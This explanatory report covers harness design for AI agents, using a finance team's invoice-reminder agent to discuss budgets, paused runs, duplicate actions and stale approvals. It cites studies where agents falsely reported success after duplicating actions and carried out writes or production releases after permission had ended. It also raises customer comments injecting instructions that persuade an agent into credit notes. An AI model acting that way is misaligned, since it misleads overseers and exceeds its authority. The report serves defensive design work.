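The $12 budget doesn't limit the total value of the credit notes that a run proposes, since each proposal might cost only $0.15 in model calls. Checking each action separately doesn't limit the total either. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that needs approval for any purchase over $100 and may not spend more than $250 a day. It makes three $90 purchases, which each pass the $100 check but total $270. A more accurate check on single purchases wouldn't help, because none of them breaks the rule by itself. The harness needs a counter for the daily total. The paper compares this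 to financial rules against splitting one large transaction into several small ones.

A counter must also cover the right period and the right person. Suppose the finance team limits credit notes to $2,000 a night, and a customer's comments persuade the agent to propose $500 for that customer every weekday. The counter resets each night, so the customer could receive $2,500 in a week if the approver missed the pattern. A per-customer counter that carries over between runs would catch this. The team might use the following limits.

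| What the harness counts | Possible limit (illustration) | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the run itself | $12 | One run |
| Reminders sent | 20 | One run |
| Reminders to one customer | One | One week |
| Credit notes proposed | $2,000 in total | One night |
| Credit notes proposed for one customer | $500 in total | One month |

The weekly limit on reminders would also prevent duplicates when several people start the job by hand. Sub-agents need to reserve these actions too, or two of them could each count nineteen reminders and send another, bringing the total to twenty-one.

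A limit on speed can slow a sudden loop. In a test of *AgentWall* (2026), a safety layer for agents on a user's own computer, an agent issued 35 commands within a minute against a limit of 30. AgentWall allowed the first 30 and denied the last five. But that limit still allows 1,800 actions an hour, so the reminder job also needs a limit on its total actions.

Some platforms already keep such a total for agents that make payments. AWS's *Create a payment session* describes a session with an expiry time and an optional maximum spend, such as $100 over one hour. The service denies further payments after the session reaches either limit. This total is separate from the cost of running the agent.

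### Stopping partway or planning to fit

A hard stop protects the budget but can leave work half done. Docker ends a run that reaches its limit and offers no prompt to continue. Anthropic pauses the session and keeps its files, so someone can raise the budget and resume the work. Both let a call already in progress finish, and Docker recommends setting the limit a little below the most the company can afford to spend.

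Another approach is to plan work that fits the budget. Netlify, which hosts websites, has agents that build new sites from a written request. Previously, an ambitious request could use up the credit budget before the agent finished, and the run would end, marked as cancelled. Netlify's *Agent Runners now use smarter scoping for new projects* (2026) announced in September that the agent now builds a working part of the site within the budget and lists the next steps. This gives the user something to look at, though it may be much less than they requested. Netlify gives no figures on how often the partial sites are useful.

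Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that helps a model plan this way by giving it a running count of its remaining tokens. The model can then choose what to do first and summarize its progress before the tokens run out. The limit is only advisory, and a model may exceed it to finish an action. The countdown also differs from the bill, because it counts each passage once even if the software resends it with every request. A company therefore still needs a ledger and a hard limit.

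If a model's budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming, it may refuse to start, attempt far less than the user asked for or stop early. Anthropic advises companies to measure how many tokens their tasks use without a budget, then start with a budget that covers about 99% of those tasks.

The finance team can plan for a shortage without relying on the model's judgment. A program could sort the overdue invoices by amount and give the agent one customer at a time, setting aside $0.50 for the final report. If the money ran out after six of nine customers, the next night's run could remind the other three, whose invoices would still be overdue.

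This doesn't work for a job that has to finish as a whole, such as moving a set of linked entries from one accounting ledger to another. Stopping after half the entries could leave both ledgers wrong. The harness should estimate the cost of the full transfer and reserve that amount before the agent moves the first entry. If the budget can't cover it, the job shouldn't start.

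## How a paused run is stored and resumed

When a reminder run has spent its $12 and still has customers to contact, the harness can save the run's state instead of discarding the night's work, then wait for someone to decide whether to allow more money. A paused run has stopped at a known point and can continue from there. This distinguishes it from a slow run, which is still working, a failed run, which stopped because of an error, and a cancelled run, which a person ended for good.

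Some products build these differences into their controls. In Helix Agents' *Interrupt and Resume*, an interrupt saves the run so it can continue, while an abort ends it permanently. In Paperclip's *Agents*, the guide to a platform for managing agents, a retry starts a new run of the same task, while a resume picks up where a lost run stopped. Under per-job scoping, a retry gets a new capability ceiling and a new $12 budget, while a resumed run keeps its old ceiling and its remaining money.

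### Why runs pause

| Reason | Example in the reminder job (illustration) | What lets the run continue |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agent proposes a $500 credit note | The approver accepts or rejects it |
| Exhausted budget | Three customers remain when the $12 runs out | Someone with the authority adds money |
| Missing information | A late customer has two addresses on file | A clerk marks the right one in the accounting ledger |
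| Operator's stop | The finance manager notices that yesterday's payments are missing from the accounting ledger | The manager resumes the run once the payments appear |

A rejection also lets the run continue, since the agent can drop the credit note and move on to the next customer. AG-UI, a protocol for messages between an agent and the application its users see, therefore counts a rejection as an answer and uses "cancelled" only when a person leaves without answering.

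An operator's stop request has to reach the run wherever it is. In an earlier version of Helix Agents, the process that received the request looked for the run in its own memory and returned an error if it wasn't there. The current version writes the request to the store that holds the run's state.

### From the stop to the restart

The harness has to stop before the action, because an approval is useless once the credit note exists. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes how the Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, does this. A developer marks a tool as needing approval, always or under some condition. When the model requests that tool, the SDK holds the call. At the end of the turn, it pauses the run and returns all pending approvals together, including any from sub-agents.

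The harness then saves the state before notifying the approver, as AG-UI requires. Otherwise, a quick approver could answer before there was anything to resume. The state also has to be in a persistent store. DataRobot's *Human in the loop (LangGraph + DRAgent)* warns that creating a new in-memory store for every request loses the paused run before the answer arrives.

With the state saved, the harness can release the computer. Akka's *How does an agent wait days for a human decision?* points out that a process kept alive to wait will end at the next restart, and that most organizations update their software several times in three days. Stored runs survive those restarts and use only storage, even when there are thousands of them. The notification should show the approver the exact action and the evidence for it, because a summary the agent writes later could leave out the detail that matters.

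When the answer arrives, the harness loads the saved state and continues the run. OpenAI's SDK continues from the interrupted call. In LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, developers divide an agent's work into steps called nodes, and a resumed run restarts the node where it paused from the beginning. If a node sends a customer a reminder and then asks an approver about a credit note, the customer gets a second reminder when the approver answers. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate node.

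Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* describes a system that replays an agent's program after a restart without repeating the model calls it has already recorded.

In AG-UI, the first run formally ends at the pause, and the approver's answer is passed to a second run. The harness should count both as one run of the job. Otherwise, the job would get a new $12 budget each time it asked the approver a question.

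### Partial answers and repeated requests

Suppose a run proposes two credit notes and the approver is sure about only one. The three designs differ in how they handle this, and in what they do when the same answer arrives twice.

| Design | One of two questions answered | Repeated resume request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The approved call goes ahead, and the run pauses again for the other | The application must make sure that it uses each saved state once |
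| LangGraph | One request can carry several answers, each matched to its question by an ID | The node starts again from the beginning, so anything before the pause must be safe to repeat |
| AG-UI | An error, because every open question needs an answer or a cancellation | The same answer must be safe to send again |

OpenAI's approach suits the reminder job better, because one disputed credit note shouldn't hold up another. But each partial answer leads to another pause, so the harness should count the 72 hours across all of a run's pauses. If each pause had its own 72 hours, the run could stay open for weeks.

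An approver may also want to change an action instead of accepting or refusing it. AG-UI lets an application return edited arguments, which completely replace the originals. The harness must check the edited action against the scope, as it would any other request.

### What the saved state contains

| Saved item | In the reminder run (illustration) | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pending action | A $500 credit note for a named customer | The approval could release a different action |
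| History | Invoices read and reminders sent | The agent could repeat work |
| Versions | The playbook and template that the run started with | The run could change instructions partway through |
| Spending and counts | $5 spent, one credit note proposed | The run could get a new allowance |
| Remaining access | The ceiling, less anything the run has lost | The run could regain access it lost after reading sensitive data |
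| Deadline and approvers | When the wait ends, and who may answer | The request could stay open indefinitely |

A newer version of the agent software may not be able to read state saved by an older one. The Python edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* recommends storing a version marker with the state, so the application can load the state with matching code. OpenAI suggests keeping two versions of the SDK installed if approvals take a long time.

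Live credentials should not be stored in the saved state. The run needs new tokens when it resumes, so storing the old ones mainly creates a risk of theft. OpenAI's SDK leaves out the keys for its tracing service by default, but it saves whatever the developer has put in the application's context, so OpenAI warns developers not to keep secrets there.

The saved state is sensitive even without credentials. A paused reminder run holds invoices, addresses and perhaps customers' comments. Any engineer who could open the store of paused runs could read the finance team's records without access to the accounting ledger. Anyone who could edit it might raise the amount of the pending credit note or lower the recorded spending. Only the harness should have access to the full state, and the approver should see only the pending action and its evidence.

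A format check would catch some damage. Khan (2026) tested five agent frameworks in *Resume Means Resume* and found that LangGraph 1.2.9 silently saved state that broke its own declared format, while AutoGen AgentChat rejected state that Khan had tampered with. Such checks would not detect a change from $50 to $500, because both amounts are valid. To detect that kind of change, the harness could sign the state when saving it and verify the signature when loading it.

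The state also needs a retention period and a deletion rule. The reminder job might keep it for as long as the run can wait, plus a week for investigating errors, and then delete it along with any copies. The rule has to cover runs that end in rejection, cancellation or expiry, since nobody will resume them. The activity log can last longer because it needs much less detail. Silverlock notes that useful logs don't require the full text of prompts and responses, and leaves their retention and access to company policy.

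### Approvals that stay in force

OpenAI's SDK lets a person approve a single call or approve the same tool for the rest of the run. The SDK stores the run-wide approval in the saved state, so it still applies when the run resumes days later on another machine. If the finance approver gave run-wide approval at the first credit note proposal, later ones in that run would go through without review, including any prompted by instructions injected in a customer's comment.

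Strands Agents, another toolkit, leaves some old answers out when it saves a run's state because, according to its documentation, saving them would give a restored agent "a standing approval". A developer can still create one deliberately. In an example from the toolkit's guide to interrupts, a user can answer "trust", and the program stores that answer in the session so that it doesn't prompt the user again. If a nightly job reused that session, trust granted on Monday would still apply on Tuesday.

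Strands has the safer default for a job that reads text from outsiders. Lasting approvals make more sense for a developer who watches an agent run the same harmless test twenty times. The reminder job's template should not offer lasting approvals for credit notes.

### Why resuming can repeat an action

Paused runs seem to survive reliably. Khan killed processes while their runs were waiting for a person, and the runs survived in all three frameworks tested this way. Problems occurred when runs resumed.

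After a crash, LangGraph repeated completed work even though it had saved the results. When CrewAI 1.15.2 restored a run, it also repeated completed work, contrary to its documentation. CrewAI rebuilt its state from the beginning, so its final total looked correct, and only an outside record showed that the action had happened twice. The harness should therefore count emails and credit notes itself instead of relying on the framework's totals.

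A second answer can also repeat an action. In Khan's tests, LangGraph ignored an answer that arrived after the run had finished. But when Khan sent a different answer to the original saved point, LangGraph acted on the first answer again. In all 80 trials with a live model, this repeated the tool call with the old value. An approver who tried to correct a mistake this way could repeat it instead.

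Simultaneous answers caused the most duplicates. When 16 processes resumed the same paused run at once, the approved action happened 16 times in each of ten trials, on both databases Khan tested. This could happen on a smaller scale if an approver double-clicked and two servers each handled one click. LangGraph doesn't durably record that it has used an answer until the approved step finishes, so a slow step leaves more time for duplicates. In Khan's fix, each process must claim the answer in the shared store before doing anything else, and only one claim can succeed. With this fix, the action happened exactly once in each of ten trials on each database.

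The connection can still fail after the answer has been claimed. For example, the mail connector might time out after asking the provider to send a reminder. If the agent checks the sent mail and doesn't find the reminder, it can't tell whether the request was lost or only delayed, so trying again could send the reminder twice.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this with nine models and six simulated services. When a request had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models almost never repeated it (0.5% of episodes), because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of episodes. Agents reported success in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated something, so the finance team couldn't rely on a run's own report to find the error.

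An idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action, prevents duplicate actions if the receiving system supports it. The system performs the action when it first receives the key and returns the original result if it receives the key again. In Li's tests, offering keys for every action reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates all came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it when they retried.

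The harness should therefore create the key and save it with the pending action before the first attempt. If it made a new key after resuming, the receiving system would treat the second attempt as a new action. Waiting longer before checking works less well. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour completed the work without duplicates in 84% of episodes, compared with 94% when the software attached keys.

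Many mail systems don't accept such keys, in which case the harness could record each reminder just before sending it and again after the provider confirms it. If a resumed run finds only the first record, it should leave that customer to a clerk. A late reminder does little harm, but a second demand for the same debt could annoy someone who has already paid.

### Do approvals and rejections take effect?

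A harness designed never to repeat an action may fail to carry it out at all. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether approved actions happen and rejected ones don't. They prepared 100 retail tasks, such as canceling an order or changing an address, and paused each one at the point of approval. From the same saved records, they ran every task once with an approval and once with a rejection. They then checked whether the resulting records matched the decision, regardless of what the agent said it had done. Both runs are needed because an agent that refused everything would pass every rejection test.

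The three models completed 293 of 300 approved tasks and carried out none of the 300 rejected ones. GPT-6.1-Sol left four approved tasks unfinished, Claude Haiku 5.5 three and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash none. In most of these cases, the model asked again about something the person had already approved. One of those questions was reasonable, because the model had found a price difference. The models left 68 of 3,300 further approvals unfinished, or about 2%.

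Deng and colleagues then tested the frameworks while keeping the models' requests fixed. In Google's ADK, each of three tasks proposed two cancellations. In all nine trials, ADK carried out only one cancellation when both approvals arrived in one reply. It carried out both when the approvals arrived separately. CrewAI recorded every approval, but in 336 of 672 trials it never returned to the approved step. These failures occurred when the paused step belonged to certain parallel or branching workflows, and all 672 trials completed after the scheduling was repaired. The trials repeat 42 proposals under different conditions, so they don't show that half of all CrewAI approvals fail.

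The last test used public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. Of the 59 workflows that the researchers could compare, four acted after a rejection. Three never checked the answer and went on to send a customer a reply, queue a video for production and publish a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path but recorded the status as "Approved". The researchers had picked workflows with approval steps they could interpret, so four in 59 isn't an estimate for n8n as a whole. Still, all four had an approval step, so a reviewer who checked only that the step existed would have passed them.

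The finance team could run a similar test before launch on a copy of the accounting ledger. The team should approve a credit note, reject the same one from the same starting point, and approve two in a single reply. In each case, someone should check the copied ledger as well as the agent's report.

### Adding money or access to a waiting run

Several products let a person give a stopped run more money. An operator can resume a run that Microsoft's TokenOps has halted. In Paperclip, an agent that reaches its budget can continue after someone raises the limit, or when a new month begins if the budget is monthly. Agents that report to another agent may propose an increase but can't approve it.

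Silverlock is stricter about access and requires a new task for anything beyond the ceiling. The two positions are compatible because money and access carry different risks. Another $3 lets the reminder run contact three more customers under the same rules, but access to payroll would give a run that has already read customers' comments payroll data it could leak.

More money can still do harm if the run is in a loop or following an attacker's instructions. The person deciding should see the spending record and the last few actions, not only the agent's explanation. The increase should be a fixed amount added to the old limit, so a run that has spent $12 may go up to a total of $15 instead of starting again from zero. It also has to fit within the team's $300 monthly budget. Limits on emails or credit notes should be treated as access limits, because raising them lets the run do more to customers.

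When the missing information is an address, a clerk should correct it on file, as with the customer's lawyer, because typing it into the answer would add it to the list of permitted recipients.

### An answer after 79 hours

Suppose a reminder run pauses at 02:00 on Friday with a $500 credit note awaiting approval. The approver is busy that day, doesn't work at the weekend and answers at 09:00 on Monday. The run has then waited

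22 + 24 + 24 + 9 = 79 hours

The run's 72 hours ended at 02:00 on Monday. The harness should then have marked the run as expired and recorded that the credit note was never issued. Friday's reminders remain sent. If the team limits proposals to $500 per customer each month, the harness should also subtract the expired proposal from that month's total. Otherwise, no other run could propose that credit until the next month.

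The approver may still have Friday's request open, with a working "Approve" button. AG-UI does not allow applications to submit an answer after the deadline, and it treats a late answer as an error. The harness also has to check the deadline, because the application might not. The harness should tell the approver that the request expired and no action was taken, because someone who sees only "Approved" will assume that the customer got the money.

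Nobody should be able to revive the run. OpenAI advises against going ahead with an action whose review has timed out, and in Silverlock's model, renewing a run's credentials can't extend its maximum lifetime. If the customer is still owed the credit, a clerk can enter it by hand or a later run can propose it again from current records, so the harness doesn't have to check whether Friday's evidence is still good enough on Monday.

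Under the limit, a run that pauses at 02:00 on Tuesday has three working days to get an answer, but one that pauses at the same time on Friday has only one. Raising the limit to 96 hours would give Friday's run Monday as well, but it would keep customers' records in storage for longer and still be too short over a holiday weekend. Akka describes passing an unanswered request to a wider group of approvers, which the finance team could do at noon on Friday, when a second approver would still have the afternoon to respond. Akka fixes the list of approvers when the run pauses, so a later change in permissions can't add anyone. The harness should still remove people who lose their authority during the wait.

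## Whether an approval still holds when the run resumes

Suppose the reminder run pauses at 02:00 on Tuesday with a credit note awaiting approval. A customer owes $1,800 and disputes $500 of it, so the agent proposes a $500 credit. At 08:00, the customer drops the dispute and pays the full $1,800. At 10:00, the approver opens the request, which still shows a balance of $1,800, and clicks "Approve". The approval arrived within the 72 hours, and the harness saved and reloaded the run correctly. But if the harness issues the credit note, the company will owe $500 to a customer who has already dropped the dispute.

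This approval is stale. It covered the effect, meaning the exact change an action makes in the outside world, with its target, amount and content, but the facts it relied on changed before the effect took place. A mismatched approval never covered the effect, as when the approver agrees to a credit for one customer and the harness issues it to another. The harness has to recheck the balance to catch the stale approval and compare the customers' names to catch the mismatched one, because neither check catches both problems.

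### Seventeen flaws in real products

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. The vendors have fixed all 17 flaws. In twelve of them, the agent could do something other than what the user had approved. For example, a user could approve a command in one directory and OpenClaw could run it in another. Similarly, after a user approved a specific version of a plugin, Claude Code could load different code stored under the same name.

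The other five involved stale approvals. For example, OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten after it was approved. GitLab's *OpenClaw may have stale policy enforcement for queued node actions* (2026) describes a case that closely resembles a paused run. OpenClaw queued actions and did not check them again on delivery, so they could still run after an administrator had tightened the rules. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the counts don't show which failure is more common across agents.

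Popular frameworks leave similar gaps. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain's approval software matches answers to waiting calls by their order, and OpenHands, an open-source programming agent, carries out every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the approval or the outside world when the tool runs. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties each decision to one call and its arguments, which guards against a mismatch but would not detect the customer's payment.

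A check can also be missing from part of a product. TYPO3's *Fail-closed approval audit and turn binding* (2026), a decision record for a content management system, reports that only one of the software's screens had tied approvals to what the reviewer saw. The software could also carry out a destructive action after failing to record who had approved it.

### Five conditions for one approval

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, which checks authority when the receiving service makes the effect permanent. The check has five conditions.

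| Condition | What the service checks | The credit note at 10:00 (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | The approval has not expired, and nobody has withdrawn it | Passes |
| Current facts | The facts behind the approval are still true | Fails, because the customer has paid |
| Finished dependencies | Any earlier step that the effect relies on is complete | Passes |
| Exact match | The target, operation and content are those the person approved | Passes |
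| Permitted path | Nobody has canceled or replaced this run | Passes |

A single approval has to meet all five conditions. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent tries to change a support ticket. Approval 3 covers the change for version 7 of the ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it.

| | Is it live? | Does it cover the current version? |
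|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it covers version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes, it covers version 8 |

A program that checked the conditions separately would find a live approval and an approval for the current version, and would allow the change. Both facts are true, but no live approval covers the change at version 8. If J stands for an approval and i for a condition, the faulty check and the correct one are

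faulty: for every i, some J meets i

correct: some J meets every i

The correct check still lets a good approval replace a bad one. If nobody had revoked approval 4, the change could go ahead even though approval 3 was out of date.

A change in the facts can also change who has to approve. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, and a revised estimate then raises the loss to $7,200. The paper distinguishes the approval, a recorded decision, from the allowance, the controller's permission to act on that decision now. The new estimate cancels the allowance, and the claim goes to a senior reviewer. Even if the estimate later returned to $4,800, the old allowance would remain void.

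### Checking and acting in one step

The service has to check and write in one step, as the ledger does when it reserves money. It can do this by locking the record, for example. If the harness only checked just before the effect, it could read the balance one second before the customer's payment arrived, issue the credit note one second after, and make the same mistake.

Santos-Grueiro tested this on three small systems, using 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized effects. Rechecking only the record before the write let nine of the unauthorized effects through. A full check in the same step as the write stopped all 12. Both methods allowed every authorized effect.

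The finance team's approvals and customer balances are in different systems, so one lock can't cover both. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a permit that works once, for one exact effect, and soon expires. The other service uses up the permit in the same step as the write. If the approver withdraws consent after the permit is issued, the permit still works until it expires. If it lasts for a time τ and each system's clock is accurate to within ε, the effect can happen no later than

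τ + 2ε

after the permit is issued. A ten-second permit and clocks accurate to a hundredth of a second would give 10.02 seconds. This requires an accounting system that can refuse a write when the balance has changed. If the vendor doesn't offer that, the harness can only check as late as possible and accept a short gap.

A system can also keep an approval valid by preventing the relevant facts from changing while the person decides. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that may spend ten credits a day and has spent nine. While a one-credit transfer waits for approval, another transfer spends the last credit. A system that checks the budget again when the run resumes refuses the waiting transfer, whereas one that reserved the credit when the wait began would have refused the other transfer.

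A reservation avoids wasting the approver's time but can hold up other work for days. The finance team could reserve $500 of its $2,000 nightly limit for a waiting credit note, because the company controls that limit. It can't keep a customer's balance from changing without refusing payments, so it has to check the balance again when the run resumes.

### Whether the model notices the change

In principle, the agent could notice that an approval no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through a task, the approval or one of its conditions changed, and the agent got either no signal, a notice of the change, or a tool for checking the status. The table shows how many runs completed the task with an unauthorized effect when nothing outside the model enforced the rule.

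| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's API refused some requests. Many of the failures without a signal were unavoidable, because none of the agent's tools could reveal the change. But in 14 of the 36 cases, an ordinary read would have revealed it, and GPT-5.6 Sol still completed eight of these without authority, while Sonnet completed nine. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12.

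For a paused run, a notice to the model may come too late. In tests with LangChain's approval software, the model requested a write, the facts changed, and a person then approved the request. The software carried out the write without consulting the model again. All 28 of these unauthorized writes went through. With the check added, all 28 failed. In the 20 protected runs with models other than Qwen, the agent then read the current records before trying again, and these runs later made 19 authorized writes and no unauthorized ones.

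In the OpenHands test, agents did real programming work, fixing old bugs in a software library, running the tests and publishing the result. In some runs, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet had 12 such runs without a check on the approval, and all 12 published to production. In 12 more runs with the check, none did; 11 published to a separately approved staging area instead, as their instructions allowed, and one stopped. The check also allowed all 12 production releases whose approval was still valid.

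The 12 unauthorized releases were unsurprising, since nothing checked the approval. But their code passed every test, so a company that measured only finished work would have counted them as successes. Santos-Grueiro found the same problem in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Its official scorer gave full credit to changes that four of the models made after the customer's permission had ended.

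### Delay and proof

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's software for selecting a valid approval, added less than a millisecond on average compared with writing the same check directly into the service. The whole exchange, including issuing and using a permit, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, a negligible delay after an eight-hour wait.

Computer-checked proofs show that the design lets no unauthorized effect through, provided that several assumptions hold. Every effect must pass through the protected service, which must check and write in one step. The services that issue approvals must be honest and never reuse an identifier. The policy must stay the same and list every fact that matters. Listing every fact is the hardest requirement for a finance team to meet. If nobody had listed the customer's balance, the credit note at 10:00 would pass all five conditions. The proofs don't cover bugs in the services'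 code or recovery after a crash.

### When the rules change during the pause

Suppose the finance manager lowers the limit on credit notes from $500 to $300 at 09:00, while the $500 proposal is waiting.

Akka fixes the list of approvers when a run pauses, on the grounds that yesterday's policy change should not silently alter a run that has been waiting for two days. This makes the wait predictable, because the approver answers the original question. It also prevents a badly written policy update from disrupting every waiting run at once.

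*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) takes the opposite approach. The system records an approval as a new fact and evaluates the action again under the current policy, so the approval alone doesn't release the action. A later policy change can also revoke permission the system has already given, if the action hasn't happened yet. The main argument for this approach is that companies often tighten rules because something has gone wrong. If paused runs kept the old rules, they could go on doing for up to 72 hours what the company had just forbidden, much as OpenClaw's queue did.

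Test results support using the current rules. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), systems that acted on a stored copy of an old policy violated the current one in 120 of 240 evaluations. Systems that read the current policy before proposing an action violated it in 1 of 240, and still carried out all 120 of the actions they were supposed to.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Akka is mainly concerned with who may decide and Fatmi with whether the action is allowed. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) offers a rule that fits between them. Restrictions apply at once, because a refusal creates no new security risk, while anything that widens access needs two signatures first. For a paused run, a company could go a little further and ignore every widening:

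permitted = allowed at the pause ∩ allowed now

Under this rule, the new $300 limit blocks the waiting $500 credit note. If the manager had raised the limit to $650, the run would still have been limited to $500. The run keeps its original template, and the tighter limit applies as an extra restriction.

Auditors also need the old rules. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) uses the current policy for live decisions and the earlier version to reconstruct past ones, so a later change doesn't make an old credit note look improper. *DelegateEval* (2026) adds that the record should show when the system received notice of a change. If the manager withdrew permission at 09:59 and the harness received the update at 10:01, an investigator would need both times to explain a credit note issued at 10:00.

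A stricter option is to cancel every waiting approval whenever the policy changes. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) allows a permission to be reused only if the policy version is the same. This is easy to verify, but fixing a typo in an unrelated rule would send every waiting request back for another decision.

### What the approver must see

An approval can cover only what the person was able to evaluate. Lecture slides from UT Austin state that "'Approve deployment' is not enough." The person has to see the exact effect, which for the credit note means the customer, the invoice, the amount and the balance before and after. The card should show the balance at the time of the proposal next to the current one, so that at 10:00 the approver would have seen $1,800 and $0.

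Trusted software should build this card from the pending action, because a description by the agent could repeat the agent's mistakes or a customer's misleading claims. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that approvals in several agent runtimes were not firmly tied to the action that followed. In the paper's own design, software that the agent can't reach creates the card, and any explanation from the agent appears in a box marked as untrusted. The paper compares this with European payment rules, which tie a payer's approval to the amount and payee displayed and void it if either changes.

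An agent can summarize honestly and still leave out facts the approver needs. In an insurance example from Bhadane and colleagues, a program finds three separate exceptions to the underwriting guidelines, and the agent condenses them into "one material issue". A junior underwriter gives approval based on that summary. The junior underwriter also lacks the authority to approve the case, which involves $8.2 million of property and needs a senior underwriter. The system they propose stores the three exceptions as facts and the agent's sentence as a claim about them, so the summary can never replace the facts.

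The approval should then release only that effect. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) lets an approval release only the saved copy of the request that the person reviewed. If the harness finds that a $300 credit would now be correct, it can't reduce the approved $500 credit and has to show the approver a new card.

An approval also needs its own time limit, because the reminder job's 72-hour limit covers only how long a request may wait for an answer. The UT Austin slides suggest limiting an approval to 15 minutes and a single use. The reminder run resumes within seconds of an answer, so such a short limit would rarely interfere with it.

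### Approvals that outlast their purpose

Many products can remember an approval so that the user doesn't have to give it again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, found that remembered approvals in several coding agents remain in force after the task or session for which the user gave them. A permission that was as narrow as possible when the user gave it can therefore be too broad later, even though nobody has changed it.

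Some of the OpenClaw fixes make a remembered approval safer by recording more of what the user agreed to, including the command's arguments, the directory and the machine. If any of these differs the next time, the user has to decide again. Santos-Grueiro accepts an "always allow" rule as long as the system uses it to authorize each exact effect separately and the recorded scope covers everything the operation takes as input.

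The reminder job's template is also a standing permission, since it lets the run send email to addresses on file without asking. But the template has a version and an owner, unlike a saved approval, which the person who gave it may have forgotten.

### The cost of asking again

Every additional check can send another request to a person. Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 hand-written cases through their own system and one that never rechecked approvals. Their system reduced the number of actions with harmful effects from 15 to 1, out of 23 that should not have gone ahead, but it increased the number of actions sent to a person from 5 to 14 out of 43. Because the comparison system couldn't recheck anything, the replay doesn't show how their design compares with an ordinary check just before the action.

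Nearly three times as many requests could undo some of the benefit, because people who see many prompts pay less attention to each. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that how well human approval works varies with workload, interface design, familiarity and time. It recommends measuring how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and testing them with incorrect proposals that the system blocks from taking effect. The finance team could include a credit note for the wrong customer once a month and see whether the approver catches it.

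A program can do most of the rechecking and involve a person only when an approval fails. How often that happens depends on which facts the approval is tied to. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, approvals tied to a whole record failed when someone changed a field that the agent had never read. Bhadane and colleagues added 10 to 20 irrelevant events to each of five cases. A system that treated every change as relevant made 74 new decisions and canceled five approvals needlessly, while one that monitored only the listed facts made no new decisions and canceled no approvals needlessly. Both systems found all 15 stale approvals in the main set of cases. However, a shorter list is more likely to omit something important, and an omission causes no visible error.

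An approval can also stand when some of the facts have changed. In one case that Bhadane and colleagues replayed, an amount changed but stayed within the same approval limit, and their system still required a new decision. For the credit note, the finance team could require only that the dispute is still open and the customer still owes at least $500. If the customer paid $200 at 08:00, the balance would be $1,600 and the approval would stand. The full payment would cancel the approval. The card should state these conditions, because the approver is agreeing to them too.

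Suppose the job proposes two credit notes a night, or 520 a year, and a quarter of the customers' records change in some way during the wait (the figures are invented). If every change required a new decision, the approver would get 130 extra requests a year. If only changes that broke the stated conditions required one, and that happened in one wait in 50, the approver would get about ten extra requests, each about a customer whose situation had changed in a way that mattered.
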